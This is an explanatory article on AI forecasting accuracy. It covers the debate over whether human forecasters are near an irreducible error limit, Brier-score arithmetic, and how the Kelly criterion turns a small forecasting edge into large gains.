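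Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what caused what. For example, a recession could help the opposition win an election and then continue into the following year. Forecasters would rightly expect a weak economy after an opposition victory, even though the victory would not have caused it. An AI could try to separate causation from correlation by forecasting many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, which are too many for a human team but feasible for an AI with more computation. Nobody has yet measured how well this works. The institute is experimenting with the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

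Nobody can score a twenty-year forecast made by a current system until the 2040s. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an advantage in forecasting years ahead, though AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a rigorous test. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The agreement suggests that the systems are consistent, but all three may have relied on the same evidence and made the same mistake.

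Alexander writes that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In his latest example, from summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that an AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for present circumstances. That method fails when progress is much faster than it used to be. Telling an AI to assume faster progress did not help, because it raised all its estimates without working out what faster progress would lead to.

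The misses may be less damning than they look, because one surprise, such as faster general progress, could make AI improve at mathematics, programming and science together. Ten failed forecasts on those subjects would then be closer to one mistake than to ten. Forecasters have also done better on narrower questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies only one clear exception among its benchmarks, a cybersecurity test on which the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. But an AI forecaster that misjudges AI progress would be least reliable on the questions about the economy or war that depend most on that progress.

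### Are people already near the limit?

If machines have caught up with the best human forecasters, they may soon overtake them, or there may be little accuracy left to gain. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that such events have a high irreducible error and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". They made this prediction particularly about teams of people, and especially about teams with simple automated tools.

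Almost everyone agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible. The claim that people are already close to that minimum is harder to defend, because, as the researcher Kaj Sotala has pointed out, the existence of a limit does not show that people are near it. Chess has a limit, since nobody can play better than perfectly, but programs went far beyond the world champion.

The history of human forecasting supports Sotala. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could separate what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Someone who had studied only ordinary forecasters might have concluded that they had reached the limit of accuracy. The study doesn't show, however, that superforecasters are also far from that limit.

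In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, published in December 2025, Richard Ren and Adam Khoja disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor. They gave a 60% chance that by the end of November 2026 AIs would be meaningfully better at geopolitical forecasting than most trained humans working without AI help. By that date the evidence showed roughly a tie. The best bot in Metaculus's summer contest ranked above six of the ten Pros, which is literally "most", but the contest covered many subjects besides geopolitics, and the highest of 274 bots probably owed some of its rank to luck. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, though there would also be a tie if AI were passing the human level on its way up.

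Alexander proposes to wait and see whether AI forecasters stop improving once they reach the level of the best humans, which would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If they keep improving at the same rate, that would count against that view, and also against the idea that people are near the limit in other skills. In July 2026 he estimated that the best AIs scored about 31 and the top Pros 36 on a Metaculus scale where GPT-4 scores 0, and that the AIs were gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate the AIs would match the Pros around the end of 2026 and reach about 42 by July 2027. He expects a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

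The bot team's Metaculus score rose by about one point from spring to summer 2026. That rise could be chance (p = 0.784), so we can't tell from these two seasons whether the team was still improving or had stopped.

### How much room there might be

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, expects AI's forecasting accuracy to level off. The study compared market prices with simple statistical models of sports results and film revenues. The markets' typical error was only 3% smaller than the models' for sports and 6% smaller for films, and Reeves thinks the remaining error may be mostly unpredictable.

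Alexander replies, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, that sports leagues try to make their games unpredictable, using salary caps and draft systems to keep teams evenly matched. In the same data, adding the teams' records to a model based only on which side was playing at home improved the forecast just twice as much as then switching to market prices did, so a small percentage improvement can reflect a lot of useful information. On Metaculus's questions, the Pros' Brier score is 0.13 better than an uninformed forecast's, compared with 0.04 for the markets on sports, so the sports results are weak evidence of how predictable politics is.

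Reeves and his colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They looked separately at games between a winning and a losing team, and the markets still had only a small advantage over a model that used the teams' records. This weakens the argument about evenly matched teams, but it does not show that wars and elections resemble football.

Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%. He also estimates how far it might go by comparing it with three earlier advances. He imagines a market that stands at 50% on an event that will happen, and asks what probability the best possible AI would give it on average. The last column below converts his figures into Brier scores on questions where the market stands at 50%, assuming the AI is well calibrated and half of the events happen.

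| If AI's advantage over top humans equals that of | Average forecast for events that happen | Implied Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No advantage over the market | 50% | 0.25 |
| Markets over simple statistical models | 54% | 0.23 |
| An elite forecasting team over ordinary superforecasters | 56% | 0.22 |
| Chess programs over grandmasters | 62% | 0.19 |

These are guesses, and Alexander admits that he relied on rough arithmetic and on AI for some of it. Chess is an especially doubtful comparison, because the rules and the position are completely known. But the gains would be larger than they look. A calibrated forecaster could give events that happen an average of 54% by saying 64% for half of the questions and 36% for the other half, and would then call 64% of the questions correctly when the market had put each at 50%.

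*Tetlock Among the Machines* gives a more direct reason to expect some improvement. AI forecasters still make avoidable mistakes. They can't open some web pages that people can read, they sometimes apply probability wrongly, and they miss connections that other forecasters notice. Fixing these faults would make their forecasts more accurate, though perhaps only slightly.

### Why the ceiling is hard to see

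Suppose an event has a true chance *p*, given everything that anyone could find out in advance. If somebody forecasts *f*, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The second term disappears when the forecast equals the true chance. The remaining term, *p*(1 − *p*), is the irreducible error, which is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and 0.09 for one with a 10% or 90% chance. Subtracting the average of *p*(1 − *p*) from the best forecasters' score would show how much room is left above them.

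Nobody knows *p*, because an election happens only once and its result is 0 or 1. Suppose a superforecaster gives 20% to each of a hundred events, and twenty of them happen. Her calibration is perfect and her Brier score is 0.16, but this record doesn't show how much better she could have done. If each event really had a 20% chance, no one could have done better. If half had a 10% chance and half a 30% chance, the best possible score was 0.15. If discoverable facts had already settled all hundred outcomes, the best possible score was 0.

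Only a better forecaster can show that there was room for improvement. If one forecaster scores 0.16 and another scores 0.12 on enough events of the same kind, the irreducible error can't have been 0.16. But if everyone who tries scores 0.16, there may still be room for improvement, because they may all share the same bad habit or lack the same information, as the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge did.

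Alexander's test is therefore better at refuting Narayanan and Kapoor's claim than at confirming it. If AI forecasters become much more accurate than the best human teams, people were not near the limit. If they level off, the cause could be irreducible error, but it could also be missing data or training that teaches every system to reason the same way.

The human benchmark will also change. Top forecasters already use AI for research, so future human teams may score better because of the AI they are competing against. A fair test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would have to specify which tools people may use, since their prediction allows simple automated tools, while Ren and Khoja's excludes AI help.

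### What a small edge is worth

Even if there is little room left for improvement, a small advantage can be worth a lot to someone who can use it often. A forecaster who wins 55% of bets at even odds, and forecasts a 55% chance each time, gets a Brier score of 0.2475, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

A rule devised by John Kelly in 1956 tells a gambler what share of their money to stake so that it grows as fast as possible in the long run. For a bet at even odds with a chance *p* of winning, the share is 2*p* − 1, which here is 10%. Each win multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1 and each loss by 0.9. After 1,000 bets with 550 wins, the original sum has grown by a factor of

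1.1⁵⁵⁰ × 0.9⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 150.

Most of this comes from compounding. A gambler who staked a tenth of the original sum every time would end up with only 11 times what they started with.

Luck still matters over 1,000 bets. With 566 wins the money would grow about 3,700-fold, but with 534 wins it would grow only sixfold. A gambler with a 55% chance of winning each bet would have about a 6% chance of finishing with less money than they started with. The calculation assumes that the bets are independent and that the gambler can still get even odds as the stakes grow.

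A co-founder of Preseen reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million, a 55,000-fold gain, in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. With the 55% edge in this example, that would take about 2,200 bets, or roughly ten a day. A machine can easily place that many, but a person might need several hours to research each one. The story is weak evidence of his AI's accuracy, because people hear about the biggest winners and seldom about those who lost their $35. The winner told Alexander that he could not do it again, since his AI had already taken most of the easy money. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes another Preseen co-founder, who expects AI systems to dominate these markets soon. They would then mostly be betting against each other, so a system could become more accurate and still earn less.

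The same edge is worth much less to someone who faces a decision only once. If one treatment has a 55% chance of working and the other 45%, a patient who knows which is better gains five percentage points over tossing a coin. A hospital that uses the same knowledge to choose for 10,000 patients could expect about 500 more successes.

Using a small edge also requires knowing how small it is. If the gambler believes they will win 55% of their bets but in fact wins 50%, then following the same rule, they will stake 10% each time. After 1,000 bets with 500 wins, they will have lost more than 99% of their money.
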